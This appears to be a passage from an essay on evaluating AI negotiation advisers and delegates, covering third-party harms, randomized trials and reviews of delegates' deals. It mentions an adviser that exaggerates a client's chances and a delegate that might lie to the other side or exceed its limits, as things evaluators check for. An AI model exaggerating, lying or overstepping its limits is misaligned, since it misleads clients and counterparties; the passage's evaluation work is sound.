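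The reviewer can inadvertently reveal one party's wishes to the other. If she shows Ana a deal that includes a joint statement, Ana will guess that Ben wants one and may demand something for it. The reviewer should ask Ben's permission first. If he refuses, she can't show Ana that deal, and the test will miss some better deals.

Both parties may also endorse a settlement that harms someone else, such as one that leaves the café's staff without their last wages. The U.S. Institute for Environmental Conflict Resolution asks participants whether they "represented all affected concerns", but Ana and Ben have an obvious reason to say yes. The evaluator should list the absent people whom the settlement would harm and, if the parties allow it, ask those people about it. A settlement that violates someone else's rights shouldn't count as endorsed, even if both parties are happy with it. The evaluator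 should report lesser harms separately, because points for Ana and Ben don't show whether the staff would accept those harms.

### Testing advisers and delegates

To test an AI adviser, the evaluator randomly assigns people rather than disputes. For example, some tenants get the AI adviser, some get a human adviser, and some get neither. The evaluator looks first at the client's verdict on the decision they made, which may have been to refuse a deal. Only that verdict counts toward the endorsement rate, so a rate of 80% among clients isn't lowered by also requiring the other party's endorsement.

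The effect of an adviser may depend on whether the other side has one too. An adviser that exaggerates a tenant's chances might win her a better offer from a landlord without an adviser, but not from a landlord whose own adviser exaggerates too. A thorough trial would include disputes in which neither side, one side or both sides have the AI adviser. It would also compare clients' beliefs about their chances with an independent estimate.

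A delegate's client may know nothing about the talks, so the reviewer has to show the client what the delegate said as well as what it agreed to. The reviewer first checks whether the delegate stayed within its limits, then asks whether the client would have made the same deal and whether the client would have wanted to be consulted at any point. The reviewer should also question the other side, mainly to find out whether the delegate lied to them.

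A company such as Walmart could review a random sample of its delegate's restocking deals. But 294 deals for one company aren't equivalent to 294 separate disputes, because they share the same instructions and many of the same suppliers. The sample could show that the delegate works well for Walmart, but a corner shop would need evidence from businesses more like its own.
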